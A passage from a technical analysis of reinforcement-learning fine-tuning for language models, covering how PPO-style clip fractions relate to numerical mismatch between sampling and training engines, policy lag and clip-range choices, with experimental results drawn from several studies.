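| 1.055 (experts, 99th) | 0.36 / 2.63 | 0.52 / 1.48 | 0.84 / 1.07 | 0.98 / 1.01 |
| 2.044 (experts, 99.9th) | 0.14 / 5.78 | 0.23 / 1.77 | 0.60 / 1.10 | 0.94 / 1.01 |

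At ε = 0.2, the ratio for a token with probability 0.05 falls outside the clip range for all four log-odds shifts, whether the shift is up or down. At probability 0.5, the ratio leaves the range for every shift except 0.336. At 0.9, it leaves only if the log-odds fall by 2.044, and at 0.99 it stays in range for all four shifts.

Rare tokens can fall outside the clip range without an extreme shift. For a token with probability 0.05, an upward shift of 0.19 or a downward shift of 0.23 is enough. On the dense model, those values lie between the 95th and 99th percentiles, and interpolation puts about 3% of such tokens out of range. On the mixture-of-experts model, the median shift for less likely tokens is about 0.16. If the shifts follow a normal or Laplace distribution with that median size, 37% to 40% of tokens with probability 0.05 start the round out of range.

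The share of tokens in a batch whose ratios are out of range before any update depends on how many tokens are rare. With the distribution of token probabilities that Yu and colleagues measured on the mixture-of-experts model, and the same guesses at typical values as before, the estimated share is 6% to 8%. This is probably somewhat too high, because the same calculation predicts that the training engine's probability exceeds the sampling engine's by more than 13% for 6% to 7% of tokens, while a cap at that level affected 4.3% in one of their comparisons. Scaling the estimate down by the same proportion gives 4% to 5%.

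The mismatch is independent of the rewards, so about half of the out-of-range tokens with a nonzero advantage would be masked. Up to about 2.5% of tokens would then be masked, more than ten times the 0.1% to 0.15% inferred earlier for GRPO's token clip on a different mixture-of-experts model. If a program uses probabilities logged during sampling as its denominators on such a model, most of the clip fraction it reports could therefore come from numerical mismatch.

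### How much routing contributes

Yu and colleagues also recorded which experts each engine selected at 6,000 positions. The model activates four experts in each of its 24 layers. The two engines' sets differed in an average of 3.69 layers per position, and they matched in all 24 layers at only 8.0% of positions.

The comparison covered the log-probabilities of up to 256 leading tokens at each position. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.079 on the dense model. On the mixture-of-experts model it was 0.240 where the engines' routing agreed in every layer and 0.457 where it differed in at least seven. Differences above 0.5 made up 0.003% on the dense model, 4.51% on the mixture-of-experts model where routing agreed, and 18.48% where it differed in at least seven layers.

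Routing disagreement at the current token can't be the whole cause, because the mixture-of-experts model had three times the dense model's spread even at tokens where the engines chose the same routes. Disagreement at earlier tokens probably contributes, since it changes the internal state that later tokens build on. Only 0.25% of tokens followed text on which the engines had agreed everywhere, which is too few to test this. A direct test would force the training engine to reuse the sampler's routes, as the GSPO team did to get GRPO to converge, and measure the remaining mismatch.

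The comparison also can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the 14-billion-parameter dense model and the smaller mixture-of-experts model differ in other ways. On the dense model, the 99th percentile of the differences was 0.25, or two BF16 steps for a logit between 16 and 32. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' view that rounding explains the dense model's mismatch.

### What recomputing the denominator hides

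Zhong and colleagues measured how the mismatch affects training by removing it. Their sampling engine, VeXact, runs the same model code and kernels as their training engine and fixes the order of additions. Its log-probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit, so any difference between a VeXact run and an otherwise identical vLLM run comes from the mismatch.

In GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B with vLLM, the mean absolute gap between the log-probabilities from vLLM and the training engine was small in every batch, but the largest gap in a batch reached about 1.0, which is a ratio of 2.7 or 0.37. The gap can also change which token is most likely. In one answer by Qwen3-8B, vLLM continued "The problem states" with "that", its most likely next token. At the same weights, the training engine's most likely token was a colon followed by a blank line, with a probability of about 0.56.

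Before GRPO, Zhong and colleagues used REINFORCE, a simpler method that takes one step per batch and has no ratio or clip. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run began to degrade after step 280, and its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The VeXact run reached 0.753. The mismatch therefore harmed training even without a ratio.

The GRPO runs on Qwen3-1.7B used four minibatches per batch and tried both sources for the denominator.

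| Sampling engine and denominator | Training reward | KL estimates from the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact, where both denominators are identical | stayed around 0.93 | reference |
| vLLM, denominator recomputed by the training engine | fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to near zero after about step 1,665 | nearly flat for the first 700 steps |
| vLLM, denominator logged by the sampling engine | fell to about 0.4 without reaching zero | rose noticeably |

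The KL estimates are averages of −log r and of (r − 1) − log r, both commonly used to estimate how far the policy has moved from the old one. Recomputing removes the mismatch from the ratio, so these estimates stayed close to VeXact's even though the reward halved. The clip fraction is computed from the same ratio, so it can't be used to detect the mismatch either.

The tokens still come from the sampling engine, so Zhong and colleagues looked for an effect on the loss by tracking −(r − 1)·A, which is zero when the ratio is 1 and has the same gradient as the unclipped objective. With the logged denominator, its average stayed near zero. With the recomputed denominator, the average differed by the sign of the advantage and rose most for tokens with negative advantage. A positive value for those tokens means r is above 1, so tokens in badly rated responses were becoming more likely under the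 training engine's probabilities.

Logging the denominator exposes the mismatch but adds noise to the ratio, and the runs still degraded. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the optimizer improves the policy as the training engine computes it, and that some of the improvement is lost when the sampling engine runs the new weights. They tested this by rescoring old responses after an update, over the first ten steps of training on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With vLLM, the probability of 17.3% of tokens moved in the direction opposite to their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

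The zero result is hard to reconcile with the measurement by Yang, Luo and colleagues, in which about half of the likely tokens with positive advantage moved the wrong way. The two tests must differ in which tokens they count or how they take the step. The 17.3% figure is better evidence that the engines behave differently than it is of how often updates go wrong in general. The reward curves are stronger evidence, since VeXact also stayed stable with two other random seeds and on Llama 3.2.

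### Separating numerical mismatch from policy lag

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate numerical mismatch from policy lag with a third probability, which the training engine computes at the weights that sampled the response:

log r = [log p(current weights) − log p(sampling weights)] + [log p(sampling weights) − log q]

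Here p is the training engine's probability for the token and q is the sampling engine's. The first bracket is the policy lag and the second is the numerical mismatch. The split is exact because the middle probability cancels.

A program that recomputes its denominators with the weights that sampled the response already runs the required pass, so it can log the spread of each part alongside the clip fraction. If the sampler lags several updates behind and the program recomputes with newer weights, the second bracket includes part of the policy lag, which then looks like numerical mismatch.

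Li, Zhou and Lan applied the split to Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, with a vLLM sampler quantized to FP8 and a BF16 trainer. The numerical mismatch stayed at about 0.02 nats per token throughout training, which is plausible because weight updates don't change the number format or the kernels. The mismatch was below 0.001 with an unquantized BF16 sampler, which suggests that quantization caused nearly all of it. Policy lag, in contrast, grows as the trainer's weights move away from those of a sampler that isn't refreshed.

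Over a long response, the quantized sampler's mismatch added up to 8.9 nats, making the response about 7,300 times less likely under the training engine than under the sampler, at identical weights. These runs allowed at most 377 tokens per response, so the log-ratios must have averaged about −0.024 or lower. They don't cancel because the tokens come from the sampler, which picks a token more often where it gives that token a higher probability than the training engine does. The average log-ratio under the sampler is minus the KL divergence between the two distributions, so it can't be positive.

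Even when the log-ratio averages only −0.02, individual tokens can fall outside the clip range at ε = 0.2. By the half-variance rule, that average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.2, and if the log-ratios were normal, about 31% of tokens would be out of range. The real share must be much lower, because the mismatch is concentrated in low-probability tokens. In the data from Yu and colleagues, the median absolute deviation of the log-ratio was 0.115 for tokens with probability below 0.5 and about 0.00001 for those above 0.999.

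The size of the total also doesn't determine the harm. The FP8 total stayed at 8.9 nats, but after a correction called score centering, the remaining gradient bias was no larger than the random variation between two batches.

Dirhoussi and colleagues similarly split the log-ratio for their FP32 trainer into log r = α + β, where α is the change in the policy as BF16 arithmetic would compute it and β is the precision gap. In a post about the study, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, put β at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per token. That corresponds to ratios of about 1.01 to 1.11, or their reciprocals, all inside the usual clip range. He adds that PPO can't separate α from β, and that β is not random noise that would average out over training.

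### The clip under quantized engines

People also cite numerical error as a reason to keep the clip. *John Schulman on PPO's second wave in the LLM era*, a third party's one-sentence summary of the views of PPO's lead author, lists numerical error, asynchronous training, noise in the forward pass and effects on entropy as reasons the ratio and the clip became useful for language models in ways the original paper did not anticipate. The experiments with quantized engines offer little support for numerical error as a reason, because the clip often fails to contain the mismatch or makes its effects worse.

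Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems, running both the sampler and the trainer in FP8, so both probabilities in the ratio came from FP8 calculations. Their errors should cancel when the weights are identical, but a small update to the weights changes the rounding, and the errors no longer match. Measured against BF16 calculations, the relative error in the ratio was 1.7 to 2.9 times the error in the individual probabilities.

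Even with the most accurate FP8 scaling, the clip fraction was almost four times that of the BF16 run. Chen and colleagues train with verl, so the logged figure is presumably the masked share. They call a token over-clipped if the clip removes its gradient under FP8 but would not have under BF16. Late in training, about 70% of over-clipping happened at the lower limit, where tokens have a negative advantage. Nearly 90% of those tokens came from responses with very high entropy, which were mostly garbled text.

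Only 6.64% of the garbled responses had a positive advantage, so training should have made them rarer. Instead they multiplied after about 100 steps, and the model's accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues describe a loop in which noise pushes the ratios of garbled tokens below 0.8, clipping removes the gradient that would make those tokens less likely, and the model produces more garbled text. Garbled text is prone to this because its tokens have low probabilities, so a small shift in their log-odds is enough to push the ratio past that limit.

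To test the explanation, they lowered the limit from 0.8 to 0.6. The surge in entropy disappeared, but rewards stayed below those of the BF16 run and responses were shorter. In another of their experiments, CISPO, which keeps the gradient of tokens beyond the limit and only caps their weights, still collapsed after about 300 steps under the same kind of FP8 training. Missing gradients therefore can't be the only problem.

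Calibrated clipping corrects for the effect of FP8 on clipping. It runs occasional BF16 passes and moves the lower limit until the clip affects the same share of tokens with negative advantage as it would under BF16, then adjusts the upper limit to restore the balance between positive and negative updates. On eight mathematics benchmarks, the 8B model averaged 57.6 with BF16 throughout, 54.1 with the most accurate FP8 scaling and 58.6 after calibration. As with ACPO, the clipping rule itself keeps the clip fraction low.

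Marek and Ryabinin quantized only the sampler and kept the trainer in BF16. With an 8-bit sampler, PPO and DAPO collapsed on Countdown with Qwen3-0.6B, although neither had collapsed when the sampler lagged behind the trainer. Their explanation is that clipping suits ratios that come from changes in the policy, and numerical error produces a different kind of ratio.

They trace the underlying instability to a term they call drift. If every response earned the same reward, the expected policy gradient should be zero, since there is nothing to learn. This holds only if the tokens come from the distribution whose gradient the trainer computes. If they come from a slightly different sampler, the average gradient pulls the trainer toward the sampler. The sampler then rounds the updated weights and is off by a similar amount again, so the pull continues. Score centering, the correction mentioned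 above, subtracts this average at every position.

The one-sided clip plausibly adds to the pull when the denominator is the sampler's logged probability. If the training engine gives a token more than 1.2 times the sampler's probability, only tokens with negative advantage keep their gradient, so the update can only lower that probability. If it gives a token less than 0.8 times the sampler's probability, only tokens with positive advantage keep their gradient, so the update can only raise it. In both cases, the remaining gradient moves the trainer's probabilities toward the sampler's. This is useful when the sampler matches the old policy exactly, but here it trains the model to reproduce the sampler's quantization errors.

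Li, Zhou and Lan explain the same collapse differently, but they assume that the denominator was the training engine's probability at the sampler's weights. That would leave the numerical mismatch outside the ratio, where the clip can't act on it. Marek and Ryabinin state that all their ratios used the sampler's logged probabilities and that they took one step per batch. The mismatch was therefore inside the ratio, and under the quantized sampler it caused almost all of the ratio's deviation from one.

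The explanation does fit Li, Zhou and Lan's own runs, whose PPO baseline recomputes the denominator just before each batch. After 40 steps with the FP8 sampler, PPO solved 26.2% of test problems and the plain policy gradient solved 26.4%, while training without mismatch reached 46.5%. Score centering also reached 46.5%, and weighting by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities, capped at 2, reached 43.2%. Their PPO took four steps per batch and did far worse without the clip, so the clip offset the harm from the extra steps but did not correct the mismatch.

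Mild quantization does not always destabilize training. When Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with an FP8 sampler, even the uncorrected policy gradient was stable over 800 steps. The same method collapsed within 200 steps when they also stored the attention cache, the sampler's memory of earlier tokens, in 4 bits. They used this severe mismatch to stand in for longer runs with a milder one, but whether the two are equivalent is untested.

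### Corrections outside the clip

One remedy, proposed by Qi, Liu and colleagues in 2025, is to run both engines in FP16, which has 16 bits like BF16 but keeps 11 significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, FP16 numbers are about 0.016 apart, an eighth of the BF16 spacing. Marek and Ryabinin describe the reduction in mismatch as large but incomplete. In mixture-of-experts models, the engines may still choose different experts despite the finer rounding.

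Other methods leave the mismatch in place and weight the loss by the second ratio, the training engine's probability over the sampling engine's. Truncated importance sampling caps this weight at a fixed value. IcePop sets the weight to zero when the ratio falls outside a fixed interval. This masks tokens much as the clip does, but regardless of their advantage.

Yu and colleagues proposed a cap that depends on the token's probability p under the training engine:

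cap = 1 + 2.3 · (1 − p)

This allows the same log-odds shift at every level of probability. A token with probability 0.05 may have a weight of up to 3.2, and one with probability 0.9 only up to 1.23. The comparison covers three mixture-of-experts models, with three training runs for each combination of method and model. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks.

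| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Truncated importance sampling, cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap that depends on probability | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

FP16 made almost no difference on these models. The gaps between the corrections are mostly small compared with the variation between runs (up to 2.5 points), so only the gains on the first model are clear.

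A few extreme tokens make the second ratio dangerous when it is uncapped. Yu and colleagues scored about 511,000 tokens with both engines at a late checkpoint of the smallest model. Their figures imply a mean squared ratio of about 23, or an effective sample size of roughly 4%. In a sample of that size, a single token with a ratio of around 3,400 could produce that mean.

Zhong and colleagues found that capping the ratios of individual tokens worked best when they also discarded whole responses whose accumulated mismatch was too large. The results were close to those of their run without mismatch. Discarding responses based on the mismatch ratio also gave higher rewards than using the PPO ratio, which combines the mismatch with changes in the policy.

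The number of tokens a correction changes poorly predicts its effect. On Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, Yu and colleagues compared their variable cap, which truncated 3.8% of tokens, with a fixed cap of 1.13, which truncated 4.3%. The variable cap raised average accuracy from 31.0% to 34.8%, while accuracy with the fixed cap fell to 8.9%, below the model's 28.9% before any reinforcement learning. Like a fixed clip range, the fixed cap mostly affects unlikely tokens.

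## How ratios spread with repeated updates, older samples and other clip ranges

Once the weights change, the importance ratios reflect policy lag as well as any numerical mismatch. The ratios spread further when training takes more updates per rollout or uses samples from an older policy. The clip range determines which ratios count as out of range. It can also affect how far they spread, because tokens past the limit lose their gradient.

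### Two updates per rollout against sixteen

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* trained each method once with 2 updates per rollout and once with 16. In the mathematics runs on Qwen2.5-7B, the 2-update setting sampled responses to 128 prompts and split them into minibatches of 64 prompts, while the 16-update setting used 256 prompts and minibatches of 16. Both settings therefore used each response in one update. By the last minibatch, the policy had taken one step since sampling in the 2-update runs and fifteen in the 16-update runs.

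Ratios spread more over fifteen steps if successive steps change the logits in the same direction. The typical size of the logit movement, κ, grows with the square root of the number of steps if the changes are unrelated, and in proportion to the number of steps if every step repeats the last one. The table assumes κ = 0.07 after one step, the value implied by the ACPO regression, and a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. It applies the log-normal model to the invented batch from earlier, in which 80% of tokens have probability 0.95, 15% have 0.5 and 5% have 0.05.

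| Steps since sampling | κ if steps are unrelated | Out-of-range share | κ if steps are identical | Out-of-range share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.02% | 0.07 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.4% | 0.21 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 0.19 | 1.7% | 0.49 | 9.3% |
| 15 | 0.27 | 4.1% | 1.05 | about 14% |

The last value is rough because the lemma's linear approximation fails when κ is near 1. Even with unrelated steps, the average out-of-range share over all 16 minibatches is about 1.9%, compared with 0.01% for a round of two minibatches.

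In the ACPO paper's 16-update runs, 35% to 50% of tokens with probability below 0.4 were clipped. The model reproduces these rates only with a κ of about 0.33 to 0.45. This range lies between the two values in the last row, as expected if successive steps partly repeated each other. The paper does not state which runs the regression came from, so the starting value of 0.07 may not apply to the 16-update runs.

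The 16-update runs also use minibatches a quarter as large, which makes each gradient noisier, and take four times as many steps over the same data at the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶. So a difference in results between the two settings can't be attributed to older ratios alone.

### Which tokens dominate the gradient

The ACPO paper tracked gradient norms while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics. When the trained policy was close to the sampling policy, low-probability tokens produced much larger gradients than likely ones. As it moved further away, the clip masked many of the low-probability tokens, and the likely tokens dominated. The paper calls this a gradient dominance reversal.

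In the paper's model, a token's expected contribution near the sampling policy is proportional to (1 − π)³, where π is the token's probability. One factor of 1 − π comes from the gradient. The other two come from the variance of the ratio, because the model assumes that advantages are proportional to how far tokens have moved. Under that assumption, a token with probability 0.05 contributes 19³, or about 6,900, times as much as one with probability 0.95.

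The paper reports that its formula also predicts the reversal at ε = 0.2, but evaluating the published formula at that setting, with the same constant link between advantage and movement, gives no reversal. At κ = 0.3, the token at 0.05 still contributes about 1,200 times as much as the token at 0.95. The version of the model with a normally distributed ratio can be checked for every κ at once. Let b = ε/(κ(1 − π)) be the distance to the clipping limit in standard deviations. The expected contribution is then proportional to

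(1/b³) · ∫₀ᵇ 2t²·φ(t) dt

where φ is the standard normal density. This expression falls as b rises, so a rarer token always contributes more, and the contributions become equal only as κ grows without limit.

The evidence for the reversal is therefore the measured gradient norms, which the paper cautions are a different quantity from the one in the formula. The clip rates may not fully explain these norms. In the paper's separate gradient measurements, the norm for tokens below 0.2 was about eight times the norm for tokens above 0.8. Losing half of the rare tokens to clipping would not close a gap that large unless the remaining gradients also cancelled one another more.

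### Opposite advice about rare tokens

The reversal may explain why two recommendations seem to conflict. Yang, Luo and colleagues found that low-probability tokens destabilize training, and reduced their influence. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, reported faster convergence and higher accuracy from updating only on high-entropy tokens, which occur where the model is most uncertain. These positions often produce low-probability tokens, so the two methods appear to favor opposite groups.

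The ACPO paper notes that Yang, Luo and colleagues used 2 updates per rollout, while Wang and colleagues used 16. After a few updates, almost all rare tokens keep their large, noisy gradients, so reducing their influence helps. After many updates, the clip has masked the least stable rare tokens, which are mostly at low-entropy positions. Selecting high-entropy tokens avoids that group and keeps tokens whose ratios spread less.

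The paper tested both recommendations at both settings. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over six benchmarks for mathematics.

| Tokens used | Mathematics, 2 updates | Mathematics, 16 updates | Countdown, 2 updates | Countdown, 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens reduced, as in Yang, Luo and colleagues | 33.4 | 26.5 | 65.8 | 57.4 |
| Top 20% by entropy | 35.4 | 35.0 | 70.6 | 73.8 |
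| Bottom 80% by entropy | 35.6 | 30.1 | 61.8 | 74.0 |
| All tokens, DAPO clip range | 38.7 | 36.0 | 73.3 | 74.4 |

Reducing the influence of rare tokens worked worse with 16 updates on both tasks, and also on questions about tables, where accuracy fell by about two points on each of two models. This fits the explanation, but the results for entropy are mixed. On mathematics, high-entropy tokens did much better than low-entropy tokens at 16 updates and about equally well at 2, as the explanation predicts. On Countdown the pattern reversed, with a gap of almost nine points at 2 updates and none at 16.

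On these two tasks, neither recommendation beat ordinary training on all tokens, so these runs don't reproduce the gains that both papers reported. The difference in updates per rollout may well explain why the original papers disagreed.

### Samples from an old policy

Policy lag also builds up when the sampler's weights fall behind the trainer's. Li, Zhou and Lan studied this by training on Countdown for 40 steps while the sampler kept its initial weights. Each step used 512 new responses, and by the last step the policy that generated them was 39 updates old. Numerical mismatch was negligible in these runs, so the log-ratio between trainer and sampler was almost entirely policy lag.

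The average lag per token, m, is negative and, by the earlier half-variance rule, about minus half the variance of the lag. Li, Zhou and Lan show that for small changes m is proportional to the square of the distance the weights have moved, so the standard deviation of the log-ratios is proportional to the distance itself. In their runs, that distance depended only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. This would not hold for unrelated steps, so the "identical steps" column of the table above is the better guide here. These runs used plain gradient descent, and an optimizer such as Adam may behave differently.

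If the lag followed a normal distribution, m alone would determine the out-of-range share and the effective sample size, which would equal e^(2m).

| Average lag m | Effective sample size | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 96% | 15% | 16% |
| −0.15 | 74% | 45% | 27% |
| −0.35 | 50% | 56% | 26% |
| −1.0 | 14% | 71% | 20% |

The share of ratios above 1.2 rises to about 27% and then declines, while the share below 0.8 keeps growing. If the lag were unrelated to the advantage, clipping against the old policy would mask a growing majority of the tokens in poorly rated responses, but at most about a quarter of those in well-rated ones.

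The measured ratios were more concentrated near 1 than the normal distribution predicts. On Qwen3-0.6B at step 40, 11% of tokens had a ratio below 0.5, compared with the 28% predicted for the measured m. That prediction corresponds to an m of about −0.27, at which the normal distribution would put 79% of tokens outside a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. The true share was at least 11% but probably far below 79%, since most tokens stayed near a ratio of 1. These runs weighted each token by its ratio, capped at 2, and did not use the PPO clip, so the clip did not shape the distribution.

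On Qwen3-1.7B, the concentrated lag had the opposite effect on the effective sample size, which fell below one half at step 11, when m was only −0.15. The normal estimate was still 74% at that step and did not reach one half until step 14. As in the earlier example of a single token with a ratio of 100, a few extreme ratios can halve the effective sample size while the clip fraction stays low.

Training began to fail at about the same step. Li, Zhou and Lan measured how far each model diverged from one trained without lag, in multiples of the divergence between two independent runs without lag. For the ratio-weighted runs on Qwen3-1.7B, this figure started to rise at step 11 and reached 152 by step 30. Accuracy fell from 33.4% before training to 0.5% at step 40.

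The lag also became less concentrated over time. On Qwen3-0.6B with score centering, the correction for numerical mismatch described earlier, the 1% of tokens with the largest lag accounted for 78% of the total at step 5 and 11% at step 40. Most tokens must have had ratios close to 1 at step 5, which implies a small clip fraction. The average lag passed one nat, equivalent to a ratio of 0.37, after step 20, so by step 40 most tokens had probably fallen below the lower clip limit.

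The masked share would have been smaller, since the clip masks a token with a ratio below 0.8 only if its advantage is negative. At step 20, the lag under score centering averaged −0.66 for tokens with negative advantage and −0.37 for those with positive advantage.

Li, Zhou and Lan also ran PPO on Qwen3-0.6B with the ratio's denominator recomputed from the newest weights before each batch, so the clip fraction did not reflect the accumulated lag. At step 40 the model solved none of the test problems, compared with 8.2% before training and 46.5% when trained without lag.

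The discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), which clips against the sampler's weights, reached 31.7%. It also applies score centering and copies the new weights to the sampler when the effective sample size falls below one half, so the result can't be attributed to the choice of denominator alone.

Even ratios against the sampler's weights can miss some of the policy's movement, because they are computed only on text that the old policy wrote. On Qwen3-1.7B, two of three DLC runs collapsed when the sampler was never refreshed, although their divergence measured on the sampler's text stayed as small as that between two healthy runs. The collapsed models had shifted probability to tokens that the initial model almost never chose. Those tokens rarely appear in old samples, so their ratios rarely counted toward the clip fraction.

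Small delays reduced performance much less. When the sampler received new weights after every step and its tokens were on average 2.85 versions old, ratio weighting on Qwen3-1.7B reached 52.9%, compared with 56.8% without lag, with one run per setting.

### A thousand updates per rollout

GRPO recipes often take about four updates per rollout. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) took 1,024 in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* Each update used 32 new prompts, so one round of sampling covered 32,768 prompts, and a full run of 4,096 updates needed four rounds. This saves time because the system rarely has to switch between sampling and training.

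With a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, the share of clipped tokens on Qwen2.5-Math-7B grew as the trained policy moved away from the sampling policy, and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the clip fraction stayed low and accuracy rose faster at first, but the run later collapsed.

The wide range keeps the clip fraction low almost automatically. A ratio can't fall below 0, so the clip never masks a token with negative advantage. A ratio can exceed the upper limit of 5 only if the old policy gave the token a probability below 0.2.

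In the runs that collapsed, the average ratio of tokens with negative advantage still dropped sharply, while in stable runs it stayed close to 1. GRPO made the tokens of badly rated responses less likely with each update, with no lower limit.

Tian and colleagues then looked for the tokens that caused the collapse. They marked each token with negative advantage whose ratio had fallen below a threshold such as 10⁻⁴. Removing only those tokens from the loss did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after the first marked one did. Once one token has a ratio of 10⁻⁴, the current model is typically thousands of times less likely to write the text through that token than the model that sampled it. Later tokens can still have ordinary ratios, so clipping each token's ratio separately leaves their gradients in place.

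Their method, μ-GRPO, combines the clip range of 0 to 5 with a rule that drops any badly rated response containing a marked token. On four of five models, it scored at least as well with 1,024 updates per rollout as GRPO did with 4. On all five models, GRPO with the standard clip range scored 4.0 to 9.1 points lower with 1,024 updates than with 4. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they understate any decline late in training.

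### Rules that react to the spread

A fixed clip range limits individual tokens but lets the overall spread vary. *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2025) proposes M2PO, which limits the overall spread instead. It masks the most extreme tokens in a batch until the second moment of the remaining ones falls below a threshold. Tian and colleagues used the recommended threshold of 0.04. The mean square of the ratio itself is about 1 for an unchanged policy, so the threshold presumably applies to the deviation from 1 or to the log-ratio. A threshold of 0.04 would then allow a typical deviation of 0.2, the same size as the usual ε.

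The two rules still mask very different numbers of tokens. In the invented batch at κ = 0.3, the mean squared deviation is about 0.008, so M2PO would mask nothing, while 5% of tokens are outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2. M2PO would begin to mask tokens at a κ of about 0.69, when about 12% are outside that range. The mean squared deviation stays low as κ grows because the ratios of likely tokens hardly move.

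M2PO's results with old samples vary widely. Tian and colleagues found that M2PO with 1,024 updates per rollout scored 0.2 to 1.4 points below GRPO with 4 updates on four models and 1.7 points above it on the fifth. Li, Zhou and Lan ran M2PO with a sampler that never updated, and it ended at zero accuracy on Qwen3-8B. With their slightly delayed sampler, it reached 23.8% on Qwen3-1.7B. Their trainer took large steps of plain gradient descent, and each result comes from one run, so the conflict between the two studies may reflect step size more than sample age.

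Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, use the clip fraction to decide when to reset the reference policy, whose probabilities form the denominator of the ratio. According to Li, Zhou and Lan, the reset happens when the share of unmasked tokens falls below 0.9. If the mask is the usual PPO clip, this means that clipping masks more than 10% of tokens.

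When that happens depends heavily on how the lag is spread across tokens. If every token's lag followed the same normal distribution, and half the tokens had negative advantage, the masked share at ε = 0.2 would reach 10% when the effective sample size was still about 97%. In the invented batch, 80% of tokens are very likely and barely move, so the masked share would reach 10% only if nearly all the others left the range and half of them were masked. The 0.9 threshold can therefore trigger very early in a batch of uncertain tokens and almost never in a confident one. DLC's threshold on the effective sample size can react to a few extreme ratios that hardly change the clip fraction.

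Resetting the reference also returns every ratio to 1, so the logged clip fraction drops immediately although the samples are as old as before.

### Wider and narrower clip ranges

Widening the clip range lowers the clip fraction even if no ratio changes. It can also let the ratios spread further, because tokens between the old limit and the new one keep their gradient. The table shows the share of ratios outside the clip range when the log-normal model is applied to the invented batch at two amounts of movement.

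| ε | κ = 0.3 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 5.0% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 2.7% |

If a trainer widens ε from 0.2 to 0.5 and the policy moves twice as far, the clip fraction still falls, from 5.0% to 2.7%. Someone who looked only at the clip fraction would conclude that the policy had become more stable. A fair comparison between clip ranges needs a measure that doesn't depend on ε, such as the standard deviation of the log-ratios or the share of tokens whose ratios fall outside a fixed interval used for every run.

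The experiment by Tian and colleagues comes closest to such a comparison, since it reports both the clip fraction and the average ratio of tokens with negative advantage. It shows that ratios can move a lot even when the clip fraction is low. But it compares only two clip ranges, under extreme sample reuse, and the wider one has no lower limit.

The ACPO paper varied the range more finely but reported only accuracy. It tested base values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in its rule for ε, where the normal value is 0.2. Average mathematics accuracy was 38.4, 39.3, 40.4 and 40.0 respectively with 2 updates per rollout, and 36.1, 37.6, 38.8 and 38.5 with 16. A base value of 0.2 was best in both settings, although the ratios should spread much further with 16 updates. The part of the range that follows the standard deviation may have compensated for the extra spread.

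The paper also tried fixed ranges on Countdown. Raising DAPO's upper limit to match ACPO's widest range improved accuracy from 73.3% to 74.7% at 2 updates and from 74.4% to 75.9% at 16. Setting both limits to ACPO's average range lowered accuracy slightly, to 72.6% and 74.2%. The paper attributes the drop to this average being tighter than GRPO's standard range. That can't be right if the standard ε is 0.2, because ACPO's ε is at least 0.2 in every bin. The average can only have been tighter than DAPO's upper limit of 1.3.

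DeepSeek reportedly trained its reasoning model R1 with a far wider clip range, using ε = 10. The range would then run from −9 to 11, and the lower limit would never apply because ratios can't be negative. A token in a well-rated response would lose its gradient only after becoming more than 11 times as likely, which is impossible if the old policy gave it a probability above about 9%.

Reaching that limit takes a log-odds shift of about 2.4 for a very rare token and about 3.1 for a token with probability 0.05. Even the numerical mismatch that Yu and colleagues measured on a mixture-of-experts model exceeded 2.4 for fewer than one token in a thousand. A clip fraction near zero in such a run would result from the clip setting and would be almost no evidence of how far the policy had moved.

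## What happens when the clip is removed or never acts

The clip fraction measures how often ratios reach the clip limit, but testing whether the clip matters requires training without it. In published experiments, removing the clip slightly helped one set of preference runs, destabilized GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, and did no visible harm to a closely related GRPO variant on the same puzzles.

### Two explanations for a low clip fraction

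A low clip fraction may mean that the steps in each round are too small to move many tokens past the limit, or that the clip removes gradients in time to keep more tokens from passing it. Removing the clip should help distinguish these explanations. If the steps are small, the ratios should stay as close to 1 as before and the reward curve should barely change. If the clip is restraining the steps, more ratios should fall outside 0.8 to 1.2, and training may get worse.

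The number of updates per rollout limits which explanations of a low clip fraction can be true. The clip can't act at the first step when the training engine supplies both probabilities, so the ratios at the second step reflect only an unclipped update. With two updates per rollout, the clip can change the second update, but the program never logs the resulting ratios, because it then samples new responses and resets the denominator. A low clip fraction in such a run shows that the first update was small. The clip can narrow the logged ratios within a rollout only from the third step on.

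The clip may still be necessary when steps are small. The masked share may average 1% over a run but spike in a few rounds, as it did in the runs by Yang, Dou and colleagues, and those may be the rounds when the clip matters. A small bias can also add up if it is in the same direction every round.

### Preference training without the clip

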